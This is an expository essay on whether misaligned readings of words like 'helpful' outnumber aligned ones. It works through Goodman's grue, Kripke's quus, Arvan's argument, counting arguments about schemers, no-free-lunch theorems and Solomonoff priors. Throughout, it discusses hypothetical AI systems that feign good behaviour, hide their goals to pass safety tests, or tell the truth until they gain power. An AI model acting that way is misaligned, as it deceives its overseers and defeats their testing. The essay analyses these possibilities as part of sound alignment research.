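# Are aligned readings of words like "helpful" outnumbered? The measures that could give the claim a meaning

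## The claim that misaligned readings outnumber aligned ones

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as the people who build or use them intend. Much of that work relies on examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chat assistants, people grade or compare answers, and a training algorithm makes a language model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer. The grades stand in for words that describe the intended behaviour. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues (2025) recount that companies often describe their aim as answers that are "helpful", "harmless" and "honest", a formula that Askell and colleagues introduced in 2021 and that much of the field has since adopted.

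A company can collect ten million answers graded for how helpful they are, and its assistant will still meet requests unlike any of them. Many ways of extending the word "helpful" to those new requests agree with every grade the company has collected. Some writers conclude that the wrong extensions vastly outnumber the right ones, so the assistant has almost certainly learned a wrong one. Whether that follows depends on what "outnumber" can mean when both collections are infinite.

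### Readings and their weights

A *reading* of "helpful" is a rule that settles, for every possible situation, whether the word applies. A situation includes the request, the answer and the circumstances, down to the date. The *intended reading* is the one that the people who chose the word and the labeled examples had in mind. Even if just ten situations lacked a label, 1,024 readings would fit the examples, because the word could either apply or not apply in each of the ten, and there is no limit to the number of unlabeled situations.

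An assistant doesn't need to match the intended reading exactly, so the *aligned set* contains all readings close enough to it to be acceptable to act on. Whether misaligned readings outnumber aligned ones depends heavily on where the set's boundary is drawn. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) draws it as tightly as possible. It treats an alignment property as a set of computable functions, and a single violation on any input puts a function outside the set. This convention counts an assistant that misjudges one recipe in a billion as misaligned, just as it does one that plans a coup. Such a strict boundary is convenient for proving theorems, but it is a poor guide to danger and makes the aligned set look smaller than it would under any practical standard.

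Comparing infinite sets of readings requires a *measure*, a rule that gives each set a non-negative weight, with the weight of separate sets combined equal to the sum of their weights. When the total is 1, the weights behave as probabilities. A reading's *prior weight* is its weight before the training examples come in, and its *posterior weight* is its weight afterwards. If the labels contain no mistakes, updating the weights means removing every reading that disagrees with a label, then dividing each remaining weight by the total that remains. Two readings that fit all the labels therefore keep the ratio they started with, so the labels cannot favour either.

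Four readings will serve as test cases.

| Reading | "Helpful" applies when | What would tell it apart from H |
|---|---|---|
| H | the answer serves the user as the trainers intended | (the intended reading itself) |
| A | the rater approves of the answer | a wrong answer that convinces the rater |
| L | the answer is long | a good answer of one line |
| S | H holds, until a given date or condition; then some other rule takes over | an example from after the switch |

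Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take two medicines together, and it isn't. Under H, a one-line warning counts as helpful. Under L, a long, friendly reassurance counts as helpful even though it is wrong, and the same is true under A if the rater knows no pharmacology. Under S, which answer counts as helpful depends on the date.

A and L are *proxy readings*, which track something that went along with helpfulness in training. One short answer with a good grade rules out the strict form of L. A fits the data perfectly because the labels are the rater's verdicts, and it fits better than H where the rater made a mistake. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, counts reward models and preference data among the imperfect proxies that training optimises. He cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimisation against a proxy first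 raised performance by the true standard and then lowered it. So the gap between A and H has consequences that researchers can observe. S, by contrast, is a *late-switching reading*, and no example of any kind separates it from H before the switch.

### Emeralds and sums

Philosophers have worried about rules like S for decades. One source of the worry is a puzzle from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998), which the lecture text *Goodman's new riddle of induction* sets out with a thousand emeralds, all of them green. It seems reasonable to infer that all emeralds are green, and the natural explanation is that a generalisation gains support from its instances. Goodman then defines an object as *grue* if it is green and somebody has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. All thousand emeralds are grue. If instances support generalisations, these emeralds also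 support "all emeralds are grue", which implies that the next one found will be blue.

Every emerald in this story keeps its colour. The word sorts stones by both their colour and when they were discovered. Similarly, S sorts answers given after midnight by a different rule, without any single answer turning from helpful to unhelpful.

The obvious objection is that the definition of "grue" mentions a time and "green" does not. Goodman replied by defining *bleen*, which covers things that are blue if someone has observed them before now and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define our "green" as "grue if observed before now, bleen if not", and would object that our word depends on a time. Which predicate looks contrived therefore depends on the vocabulary one starts from.

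The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) says that learning by induction requires a distinction between "projectible and non-projectible predicates", meaning words whose past pattern we may extend and words whose pattern we may not. The encyclopedia entry *Goodman, Nelson Henry* makes the point about the general rule that if some percentage of the Fs so far have been Gs, we should expect the same percentage among the rest. This rule supports too many hypotheses equally well. Goodman (1984) asked for "right categorization" and held that wrong categories spoil an induction even when its conclusion happens to be true. Something other than the thousand emeralds must give "green" more weight than "grue", and for a learner this is its prior. The popular candidate is a prior that favors simplicity, but simplicity must first be carefully defined.

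Saul Kripke's version, from his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, concerns meaning. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, retell it for language models. Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and who now faces 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic asks how she knows that by "plus" she has meant addition all along, when she might have meant *quus*:

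$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum she has ever done fits both addition and quaddition, as well as infinitely many other quus-like rules. The sceptic asks what fact about her past makes 125 the answer that agrees with what she meant. The sceptic doesn't dispute arithmetic or predict anything about the world, which is why Barman and colleagues separate this puzzle from Hume's older doubt about induction. She might reply that she is disposed to add, but the sceptic can then ask how she knows she is disposed to add rather than quadd, since both rules have given the same answers so far.

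Kripke's puzzle, applied to "helpful", is more basic than Goodman's. Goodman takes H as given and asks why a learner should prefer it to S. Kripke asks what makes H, and not S, the reading the trainers intended, given that they too have used the word only finitely many times. His answer was that a community's continuing practice of correction decides which extension counts as right. Anyone who compares aligned readings with misaligned ones has to accept that answer or find another account of the intended reading, because without one no reading counts as aligned. Barman and colleagues caution that a speaker stays answerable to other speakers, whereas a model under test is checked only against a benchmark, which is a fixed set of cases with verdicts already recorded.

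They also offer evidence that the worry applies to real models. They measured exact accuracy on addition as the answers grew longer than the numbers each model had met in training. All the models were close to perfect within the trained range and collapsed beyond it. Six remedies from the literature often extended the range, sometimes considerably, but none prevented the collapse. So a learner can agree with a rule on everything it has seen and depart from it soon afterwards. But the models all broke down at the edge of the trained lengths, even though infinitely many quus-like rules break somewhere else, at 57 or at some arbitrary number far inside or outside the range. The models therefore seem to favour some of the rules that fit their training over others, and a list of possible rules doesn't show which ones they favour or how strongly.

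### Arvan's argument

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, turned these puzzles into an argument about AI. He published it in the journal *AI & Society* in 2024 and restated it for general readers in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), an opinion article for Scientific American. The argument has five steps.

1. A large language model can meet endlessly many prompts and situations, so the functions it might have learned are, for all practical purposes, infinite in number.
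2. Any evidence about the model covers a tiny part of those situations. No model has ever held real power over humanity, for instance, so no test has shown what one would do with it. Looking inside the network does not escape the problem, because researchers interpret its parts largely through behaviour they have already observed.
3. For any function we would welcome, there is another that matches it so far and departs later. Arvan's pair is "tell humans the truth" and "tell humans the truth until I gain power over humanity", where the second function fixes the moment at midnight on 1 January 2026 and has the model lie for its own ends from then on. Up to that midnight the same data fit both.
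4. The date was arbitrary, and so was what came after it. Each aligned function therefore has infinitely many misaligned companions that fit the same evidence.
5. So misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, at every moment and however much evidence has come in.

No language model took power at midnight on 1 January 2026. On Arvan's view this changes nothing, because it rules out only one function, and the versions dated 2027, 2028 and so on remain.

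The first step is imprecise, but this doesn't affect the argument, because steps two and three need only a single untested situation. Arvan calls the possible prompts "uncountably" many, but finite strings of text form a countable set, and a network with a fixed number of parameters of finite precision can compute only finitely many functions. According to his article, ChatGPT has about 1.75 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, that allows 2 to the power of 28 trillion settings, which is finite but far too many to test.

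One reply to the second step is that engineers have evidence besides tests. Nobody can try every pair of numbers on a division circuit. After a flaw in the Pentium's divider led to an expensive recall in 1994, Intel turned to formal verification, which proves from a design that the circuit is right for all inputs. This reply applies less well to "helpful", which lacks the short, exact specification that a divider has. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) also proves that no verification procedure can certify only aligned systems, cover the full range of inputs and run in polynomial time all at once, though any two of these are possible together.

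The Scientific American article also makes a separate argument, and the two are easily confused. Arvan writes that models learn to reason strategically, and that the best strategy for a system with misaligned goals is to hide them. If so, a misaligned system would pass safety tests about as often as an aligned one, and good results would be weak evidence of alignment. This is a reason to distrust the tests, but not a reason to think misalignment was likely before anyone ran them.

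The argument goes wrong in step five, which moves from how many functions there are to how probable they are. Arvan's article hints at this problem when it says that infinitely many aligned *and* misaligned goals fit the same safety data. The same five steps could be applied to gravity. Gravity has held every day so far, but that record fits equally well with gravity failing in 2027, 2028, or any later year. If the last step were valid, gravity would almost certainly be about to fail.

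Most people answer the gravity case by saying that the permanent law is simpler. Arvan's article never mentions simplicity. A defender of his argument could accept that answer for physics but reject it for language models, arguing that training has tangled and unforeseen side effects, so we have no reason to expect a simple result. This may be right, but it is a claim about which functions training tends to produce, so anyone who makes it is weighting functions by likelihood rather than counting them.

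### Existence, number and probability

This argument combines three claims: that misaligned readings that fit the data *exist*, that there are *more* of them than aligned readings, and that a trained system is more *probably* following a misaligned reading than an aligned one.

Misaligned readings exist, and grue and quus are enough to prove it. This matters in practice because anyone who wants a guarantee has to exclude every misaligned reading, however improbable. The formal results address such guarantees. Großmann reports that Agarwal shows that finite observations cannot in general certify an alignment property over an unbounded range of inputs. He adds that such theorems concern the worst case and leave room for guarantees on restricted systems. He concludes that general guarantees across open-ended conditions are unattainable. That is already a strong thesis, which requires no estimate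 of how likely misalignment is, and Arvan's conclusion goes well beyond it.

The claim that misaligned readings outnumber aligned ones has a clear meaning only if the number of readings is finite. So the claim alone can't show that misaligned readings are probable, rather than just that they exist.

The total probability of the misaligned readings depends on the measure, even when the list of readings stays the same. Suppose the list contains the aligned reading H and infinitely many late-switching readings S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, where S₁ departs from H on the first day, S₂ on the second, and so on. If H has a prior weight of 0.99 and the others share the remaining 0.01, each getting half as much as the one before, then the misaligned readings outnumber H but have a total probability of only 0.01. If the two weights are swapped, the same misaligned readings have a total probability of 0.99.

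It also determines what we can learn from experience. In the pessimistic version, H starts with a weight of 0.01, and each day without a departure rules out one more late-switching reading. After ten such days, the remaining late-switching readings have a combined prior weight of about 0.001, and H's posterior weight has risen to about 0.91. If the weights fall off more slowly, so that the reading that switches on day *t* has a prior weight of 0.99/(*t*(*t*+1)), H's posterior weight is only 0.10 after ten days and takes about a thousand days to reach 0.91. But as long as H starts above zero and the infinitely many weights add up to a finite total, the total weight of the remaining late-switching readings shrinks towards zero and H's posterior weight approaches 1. This contradicts Arvan's conclusion that misalignment stays vastly more probable after *any* amount of evidence. For readings that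 switch on a date, that conclusion could hold only if H started with zero weight or if the weights did not add up in the ordinary way.

Readings that call for different behavior once a *condition* is met are more troublesome. "Tell the truth until you hold power over humanity" survives ordinary testing because the condition never comes up. Unless a test creates the condition, or a convincing imitation of it, the ratio of this reading's probability to H's stays where the prior put it, whether that is one to a million or a thousand to one. This is the core of Arvan's worry, and it is serious. It also makes the result depend entirely on the prior.

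Others besides Arvan have made arguments of this kind. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attack a similar one about schemers, AI systems that feign good behaviour while they pursue other ends. According to that argument, more kinds of goal would make a system a schemer than would make it benign, so training will probably produce schemers. That conclusion, too, follows only if "more" means "more probable".

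*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) uses the kind of probability distribution that the claim is missing. It extends PAC learning, the standard mathematical account of when success on a sample carries over to new cases from the same source. The extension starts with a probability distribution over proxies, each with its own loss function, distribution of examples and threshold for acceptable loss, and analyzes how many proxies a learner must observe before it does well on the rest of the family. The resulting guarantees depend on how well the family represents the intended objective and on the assumed link between observed and unobserved proxies. Anyone applying the theory has to supply both the family and that assumption.

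## Counting readings and giving each the same weight

The simplest way to defend the word "outnumber" is to count the readings and treat them all as equally likely. If there are infinitely many readings, the first problem is how to count them.

### Pairing off infinite sets

This count includes only readings that someone could state in a finite text. A network is finite, so the restriction leaves out no reading it could follow. All finite texts can be listed, shortest first, so these readings can be listed too. The aligned set is infinite, as is the misaligned set, because an assistant that misjudges one odd request is still acceptable, and there are infinitely many requests that could be the one it misjudges. The misaligned readings would outnumber the aligned ones if the aligned set held only H.

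We can list the aligned readings as G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on, and the misaligned readings as M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. If we pair G₁ with M₁, G₂ with M₂ and so on, neither list has anything left over, which is the standard test for two infinite sets being the same size. But we could also pair G₁ with the first thousand misaligned readings, G₂ with the next thousand and so on, and again use up both lists. Or we could give each misaligned reading a thousand aligned partners, so pairing can produce whatever ratio we like.

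Equal weights don't rescue the count, because no probability distribution spreads itself evenly over an endless list:

1. Suppose every reading has the same weight *w* and the weights add up to 1.
2. If *w* = 0, they add up to 0.
3. If *w* > 0, any group of more than 1/*w* readings already weighs more than 1.

The proof assumes *countable additivity*, which means that the weights of infinitely many separate sets add up just as those of two sets do. Without that assumption, one could define a set's weight as the limit of its share of the first *n* entries in the list as *n* grows. The answer then depends on the order of the list. The aligned readings weigh 1/2 if they alternate with the misaligned ones, but the same readings weigh 1/1000 if the list is reordered so that one aligned reading follows every 999 misaligned ones.

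There is one even-handed measure on an infinite collection, but it requires readings that nobody could state. It uses a fair coin toss in each situation to decide whether "helpful" applies there. Each reading then has weight zero, and so does the set of all readings that go wrong in fewer than 1% of situations, because in the long run coin tosses agree with H only half the time. Arvan's claim that misalignment stays vastly more probable after any amount of evidence is true under this measure.

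In a footnote to *Scheming AIs* (2023), AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith writes that the space of possible goals seems infinite in a way that calls for a measure rather than a count, although a real computer allows only finitely many parameter settings. A finite example also shows a drawback of the coin-tossing measure.

### Twenty new cases

Suppose the labels have settled every case except twenty, and in each of the twenty "helpful" either applies or doesn't. Then 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 readings fit the data, and exactly one of them is right throughout. If we tolerate up to two errors, the aligned set grows to 211 readings:

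$$\frac{1+20+190}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.02\%$$

The fraction shrinks quickly as cases are added. With a hundred new cases and the same 10% tolerance, or ten permitted errors, it is about 1.5 in 10¹⁷. For a finite collection, misaligned readings therefore vastly outnumber aligned ones.

About 74% of the other million readings get between eight and twelve of the twenty cases wrong, which is about as accurate as flipping a coin. The rater's-approval reading A is one entry in the list and has the same weight as H, so the count gives us no reason to expect A over H. It instead makes a noisy reading probable. An assistant following a typical entry would treat a warning about one pair of medicines as helpful and an equally good warning about another pair as unhelpful. This inconsistency would make the assistant useless, but also hardly capable of carrying out a plot.

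Labeling some cases also never removes the noise in the others. For any unlabeled case, each surviving reading can be paired with the one that differs from it only on that case. The word applies under one reading in each pair and not under the other, so the probability that it applies is exactly 50%, however many other cases are labeled and whatever their labels are. Even if nineteen of the twenty cases are labeled, all in agreement with H, the probability for the twentieth is still 50%.

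Philosophers know that equal weighting can lead to scepticism about induction. Michael Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009) considers a process with two possible outcomes. If every sequence of outcomes is equally likely, a run of *i* identical outcomes has probability (½)ⁱ and a run of *i* + 1 has probability (½)ⁱ⁺¹. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next outcome will be the same, which is ½ however long the run has been. Schwarz's example in *Simplicity and indifference* is a set of 1,000 ravens, each black or white, of which we have seen 100, all black. With equal weights, the probability that the rest are also black is 2⁻⁹⁰⁰, which has 270 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

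In machine learning, the same fact lies behind the *no-free-lunch theorems*, the best known of which are due to David Wolpert. Lattimore and Hutter prove a simple version in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011). Give every possible labeling of the cases the same probability. Then for any learning algorithm and any training data, the expected error rate on unseen cases is

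$$\frac{|Y|-1}{|Y|}$$

where |Y| is the number of possible labels. With two labels every algorithm is wrong half the time, and with ten labels it is wrong nine times in ten. A random guesser does equally well. Wolpert's theorems score learners only on cases outside the training set, and he explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that this keeps a learner's ability to reproduce its training set from distorting the comparison.

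Lattimore and Hutter attribute these theorems to the uniform prior, under which a thousand years of blue skies leave tomorrow's sky as likely to be green as blue. They reject the common claim that the theorems prove no general-purpose learner can exist. Rathmanner and Hutter make the same argument in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), where they say that every version of the theorem assumes a world with no pattern for a general learner to exploit, while our world is full of patterns.

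Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, connects the theorems to predictions of AI catastrophe and compares both with a creationist argument. The creationist says that almost no arrangement of amino acids makes a working protein, so proteins can't have arisen without a designer. This treats evolution as one blind draw and ignores selection. Gyges thinks the case for near-certain doom makes the same mistake about training. That is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on equal weights. It doesn't apply to people who hold that nearly every reasonable measure disfavours friendly goals, because their argument no longer relies on equal weights and has to be answered separately.

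If giving every reading equal weight shows that an assistant has probably misread "helpful", it also shows that the assistant has probably misread every other word it learned to use from examples. But assistants cope with new sentences every day, which is evidence against weighting the readings equally.

### Which possibilities are the equal ones?

The usual justification for giving the readings equal weight is the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when we know of nothing that favours one over another. To apply it, we have to decide what counts as one possibility, and a puzzle from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand shows how much the probabilities depend on that decision.

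An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. If we draw a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- Choose the chord's two endpoints at random. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first endpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the second endpoint falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The answer is 1/3.
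- Choose a radius, then a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at a right angle to the radius. The chord is longer if the point lies in the inner half of the radius. The answer is 1/2.
- Choose a random point anywhere inside the circle as the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer if this point lies inside a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The answer is 1/4.

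Each method treats the possibilities evenly. They disagree because "at random" means nothing definite until somebody says how the chord is drawn.

Readings have the same problem. In the twenty-case example, the aligned set can weigh almost anything, depending on what we treat as equal:

| What gets equal weight | Number of items | Weight of readings with at most two errors |
|---|---|---|
| each reading | 1,048,576 | 0.02% |
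| each possible number of errors, from 0 to 20 | 21 | 14% |
| "acceptable" and "not acceptable" | 2 | 50% |

Sometimes one way of dividing the possibilities is clearly natural and the others are contrived, as may seem true of the first row and the rest. Huemer imagines a playing card in someone's pocket and asks whether it is the four of clubs. We could get 1/6 by first dividing the cards into threes, fours and everything else, and then dividing the fours into clubs and others, but nobody would take that answer seriously as an alternative to 1/52.

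Arvan's late-switching readings are harder to count. If we count one reading for each day in the next ten years on which a departure from H could begin, there are about 3,650 of them, and H gets 0.03% of the weight. If we count one per year, as Arvan's examples do, there are ten, and H gets 9%. Counting one per second would bring H's share close to zero. Nothing about language models makes any of these units the right one.

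### The parody about overfitting

Belrose and Pope test counting arguments by making one whose conclusion we can check. They are criticizing Carlsmith's version of the counting argument about schemers. In that argument, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training, but a schemer can do well with almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now helps it achieve any of them.

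Their parody replaces schemers with networks that *overfit*, meaning they fit the training examples but fail on new ones. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits may do anything on the unseen cases. So there are "more" overfitting networks, and we should expect training to produce one.

Belrose and Pope quantify this using a network that learns to add four-digit numbers, an example from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* by Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022). There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million ways to assign answers to problems, or about 1.10 × 10^430,100,828. They say the network trained on 992 problems, and about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 of the assignments get all 992 right. The share of these that also get more than half of the remaining problems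 right is so small that their high-precision software rounded it to zero.

By the no-free-lunch formula, a typical assignment would get one unseen problem in 19,999 right, since there are 19,999 possible answers. That is about 5,000 of the remaining 99,999,008 problems. Belrose and Pope report that the trained networks do generalise to the test problems. They add that a larger network can express more functions, most of them bad, so the count predicts that larger networks should generalise worse. In practice, wider networks usually generalise better. The count also doesn't predict when networks will succeed. Caballero and colleagues find delayed, sharp turns in performance on arithmetic as scale increases, but the share of good functions is negligible on both sides of any such turn.

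This defeats the inference from "more functions" to "more probable", including the last step of Arvan's argument, but it doesn't show that a trained network has learned the intended rule. Some networks fit the training data and fail on new data, and the addition models that Barman and colleagues tested failed on longer sums. So a network's success on problems from the range it was trained on doesn't show which rule it will follow outside that range.

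A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out a further difficulty for the parody. A capable schemer would avoid detection by giving the right answers on a held-out test, which an overfitting network would fail. The fact that networks pass such tests is therefore strong evidence against overfitting but much weaker evidence against scheming. Other commenters hold that one should count programs or parameter settings rather than functions, which gives a different measure.

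### What can be said for indifference

Belrose and Pope reject the principle of indifference altogether. They argue that coins and dice seem to support it only because people make them to land on each side equally often. Applied to every orientation in which a die might come to rest, the principle predicts that dice will often balance on a corner.

The principle of indifference is hard to abandon entirely, though. Schwarz imagines a murder that only the gardener, the butler or the cook could have committed. With no further evidence, it would be a mistake to be confident that the gardener did it, and it is hard to explain why without some principle of this kind. Huemer thinks the principle is nearly true by definition if probability measures how much reason we have to believe something. When we have no more reason to believe one thing than another, we have equal reason to believe both.

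Carlsmith himself doubts the argument that Belrose and Pope parody, which he calls the *strict* counting argument, because training may favour one whole class of model over another. If we don't know whether Bob prefers Mexican, Chinese or Thai food, then his city having ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one is only weak evidence of where he ate. Carlsmith also shows how training could overcome a huge numerical disadvantage. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each training step can halve the space of goals, a hundred steps are enough to offset that ratio, and he understands that a large training run may take more than a million. The figures are invented, and the halving works only if something in training favours non-schemers. Labels alone don't favour them when both kinds of model fit the labels equally well.

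Carlsmith is instead swayed by the *hazy* counting argument. On this argument, there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to become a schemer and still do well in training, so the possibility deserves substantive weight unless we have some account of why training won't select a schemer. The number of ways still matters. He wouldn't give the same weight to the possibility of a model that behaves well because it wants its developers to get pay rises, since that depends on one peculiar motive. He calls the argument "unprincipled and informal", and he worries that it appeals to him partly because people around him take scheming seriously.

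Belrose and Pope answer that the same argument applies to overfitting. There are many ways to overfit, so by that reasoning overfitting deserved substantial weight, yet it mostly didn't happen. Carlsmith accepts the comparison but denies that it hurts his argument. He replies that before anyone had trained these networks, it would have been reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability, and that a probability can be reasonable even if the prediction turns out false. If the success of training shows that it also disfavours schemers, someone should explain which tendency of training is responsible and why schemers lack what it favours.

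A small calculation supports Carlsmith's point about the prior. Suppose someone starts out 90% sure that a network will behave arbitrarily on new cases and 10% sure that it will follow H. Twenty correct answers to new yes-or-no cases reduce the 90% to less than 0.001%. A heavy prior on overfitting therefore does little harm, because testing corrects it, whereas testing can never correct anything if every reading gets equal weight. But a schemer would also get all twenty right, so the test doesn't change the probability of a schemer relative to H. The hazy argument is a reason to keep the possibility of scheming open, but it gives no figure and comes nowhere near showing that misalignment is vastly more probable than alignment.

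Huemer's more exact repair is that when one set of possibilities explains another, we should spread probability evenly over the first set. Suppose Sue takes between one and two hours to drive 100 miles. If every duration is equally likely, the probability that she took less than an hour and a half is 1/2, but if every average speed is equally likely, it is 2/3. Her speed explains how long the trip took, so Huemer chooses 2/3.

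He treats the process with two outcomes in the same way. The process has some fixed chance *c* of producing the first outcome, and this chance explains the sequence we see. So Huemer gives equal weight to every value of *c* between 0 and 1, and after *i* identical outcomes the probability of another is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 c^{\,i+1}\,dc}{\int_0^1 c^{\,i}\,dc} = \frac{i+1}{i+2}$$

After 98 identical outcomes in a row, the probability that the next will be the same is 99%, so it is again possible to learn from experience. The derivation assumes that chances govern events. If laws and chances only summarise what happens, as followers of David Hume hold, then individual events are more basic than the chances, and the probability is again 50%, as the sceptic claims.

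Even if we accept Huemer's chances, the formula doesn't favor H over a late-switching reading S. Suppose 98 labels have all agreed with H. The formula then gives a 99% probability that the next label will agree with H. The same labels also agreed with S, so the formula gives S 99% too. If S switches at the next label, the two probabilities can't both be right. Huemer avoids this conflict by setting aside predicates like "grue" at the start, so his principle relies on a choice of vocabulary that it doesn't supply.

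Belrose and Pope consider whether his restriction might rescue the count of schemers, on the view that an AI's goals explain its behaviour. They reply that talk of goals only summarises behaviour. Even if they are wrong about that, the count fails, because the training data, the training method and the network's random starting parameters explain the goals, and equal weights on goals would ignore all three.

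Schwarz instead suggests restricting equal probability to hypotheses that are equally simple and equally specific. H and S could then differ in weight before any labels come in, provided there is a language in which to measure their simplicity.

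## Weighting readings by the length of the program that states them

Anyone who can state a reading of "helpful" precisely enough for a machine to follow can write it as a program that takes a description of a situation and prints 1 if the word applies and 0 if it doesn't. The program's length measures how simple the reading is, and shorter programs get more weight. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed this idea in the 1960s. Once someone has chosen a programming language, every such reading has a definite weight.

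### Random bits on a program tape

A fixed machine U can run any program, where each program is a string of 0s and 1s. A set of programs is *prefix-free* if no program in it is the beginning of another. If 10 is in the set, for example, then 101 and 1001 are not, so U needs no separate marker to show where a program ends.

Now suppose we fill the machine's input tape by tossing a fair coin for each bit.

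1. A program *p* with a length of ℓ(*p*) bits comes up with probability 2 to the power of −ℓ(*p*). For a three-bit program this is 1/8.
2. Two different programs can't both come up, because one would have to be the beginning of the other.
3. The probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other add up to at most 1, so

$$\sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)} \le 1$$

This is the *Kraft inequality*. It holds for an endless list of programs, where equal weights are impossible.

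The *universal prior* of a reading R is the probability that the coin tosses produce a program for it:

$$w(R) = \sum_{p \text{ computes } R} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

If the shortest program for a reading R has K(R) bits, R weighs at least 2 to the power of −K(R), and each additional bit halves this minimum. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) restates Solomonoff's own formula, which applies to sequences, such as a list of labels. The prior M(*x*) of a sequence *x* is the sum of the weights of all programs whose output begins with *x*. The predicted probability of a next label is the prior of the sequence with that label added, divided by the prior of the sequence so far.

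In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter reaches the same prior by counting. He pads every program to the same length with bits that have no effect and treats all the padded strings as equally likely. A three-bit program padded to ten bits has 128 versions out of 1,024, which is 1/8 again. So the universal prior also assigns equal weights, but to program texts rather than readings. Hutter points out that learning is impossible when coin tosses produce the data directly, as in the no-free-lunch theorems, but becomes possible when a universal machine runs the tosses as a program to produce the data.

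The universal prior also solves a problem with Huemer's even spread over chances, which lets a learner predict the next label but never become confident in an exact rule. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate the problem with ravens in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. After 1,000 black ravens, Huemer's method gives a 99% probability that the next ten will be black and a 0.1% probability that the next million will be. The probability that every raven in an endless series is black stays at zero however many black ravens are seen, because an even spread over all chances between 0 and 1 gives no weight to the exact value 1. Rathmanner and Hutter's first repair is to put half the prior on that value, which makes "all ravens are black" about 99% probable after 100 black ravens. But favouring this one hypothesis seems arbitrary. The universal prior gives some weight to every value that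 a program can compute, and likewise to every reading that a program can follow, including H.

### Readings that switch on a date

We can build a late-switching reading by putting a short piece of code and a day number *t* in front of a program for H. The code runs H's program for every situation before day *t* and gives some other verdict *b* from then on. Hutter uses this construction to work out how much probability the universal prior gives to a sequence breaking its pattern.

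Suppose the extra code takes *c* bits and the day number takes *d*(*t*) bits. Every program for H then yields a program for "H until *t*, then *b*" that is longer by *c* + *d*(*t*) bits, and these programs together weigh

$$2^{-c} \cdot 2^{-d(t)} \cdot w(H)$$

The machine must detect where the day number ends, so the codes for the days are prefix-free too. By the Kraft inequality, the factors for all the days add up to at most 1. The readings for all possible switch days together therefore weigh at most 2^(−*c*) times as much as H.

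The same holds if any other later rule replaces *b*, because that rule needs its own program and the Kraft inequality applies to those programs too. Arvan is right that the date and what follows it are both arbitrary, and that H therefore has infinitely many misaligned variants, but under this measure their combined weight is a fixed fraction of H's.

For a worked example, write *t* in binary and put one 0 in front for each digit after the first. Day 5, which is 101 in binary, becomes 00101. This code takes

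$$2\lfloor \log_2 t \rfloor + 1$$

bits. Suppose also that the extra clause costs 10 bits. A switch on day 1,000 then costs 29 bits, so that reading weighs about one 540-millionth as much as H. To add up all the days, group them by their number of binary digits. Day 1 contributes 1/2, days 2 and 3 contribute 1/4, days 4 to 7 contribute 1/8, and so on, for a total of 1. All the late-switching readings together therefore weigh 2⁻¹⁰ as much as H, or about a thousandth. After 1,023 days without a switch, the first ten groups are gone and the rest contribute 2⁻¹⁰, so the surviving readings weigh 2⁻²⁰ as much as H, or about a millionth. A day counts here only if somebody has labeled an example from it.

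The universal prior uses the shortest program that prints each day number, so some distant days get much more weight than under the code above. Day 10¹⁰⁰ takes 665 bits in that code, but a program of perhaps 30 bits could print it. With the 10-bit clause, a switch on that day weighs about 2⁻⁴⁰ as much as H, and the total weight of the switches still to come can't fall below this until 10¹⁰⁰ days have passed.

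The total remaining weight goes to zero, but more slowly than any computable rate. Take any computable schedule that falls to zero, and let *t*ₖ be the first day on which it is below 4⁻ᵏ. A short program can find *t*ₖ from *k*, and *k* takes only about 2 log₂ *k* bits to state. A switch on day *t*ₖ therefore has a weight of at least some constant divided by *k*², which for large *k* is far more than 4⁻ᵏ. So the remaining weight eventually stays above the schedule.

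Hutter notes that the universal prior also gives a break in the pattern more probability on days that are easy to describe, such as day 2²⁰, than on comparable random days. He finds this odd but "not completely absurd", and recalls the software failures that people expected on 1 January 2000. For most days *n*, the probability of a break is at most about 1/*n*.

Hutter also gives a limit on the total error, which is the sum of the probabilities that the learner gave to the wrong label at each step in a series. This total is at most 0.69 times the number of bits in the shortest program that prints the labels. If H took 1,000 bits, the total would be at most 693, even for a billion labels. But Hutter says that such totals suit a learner that keeps getting corrected. They guarantee nothing about the next case after a fixed number of examples, which is the situation of a trained assistant that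 gets no further labels.

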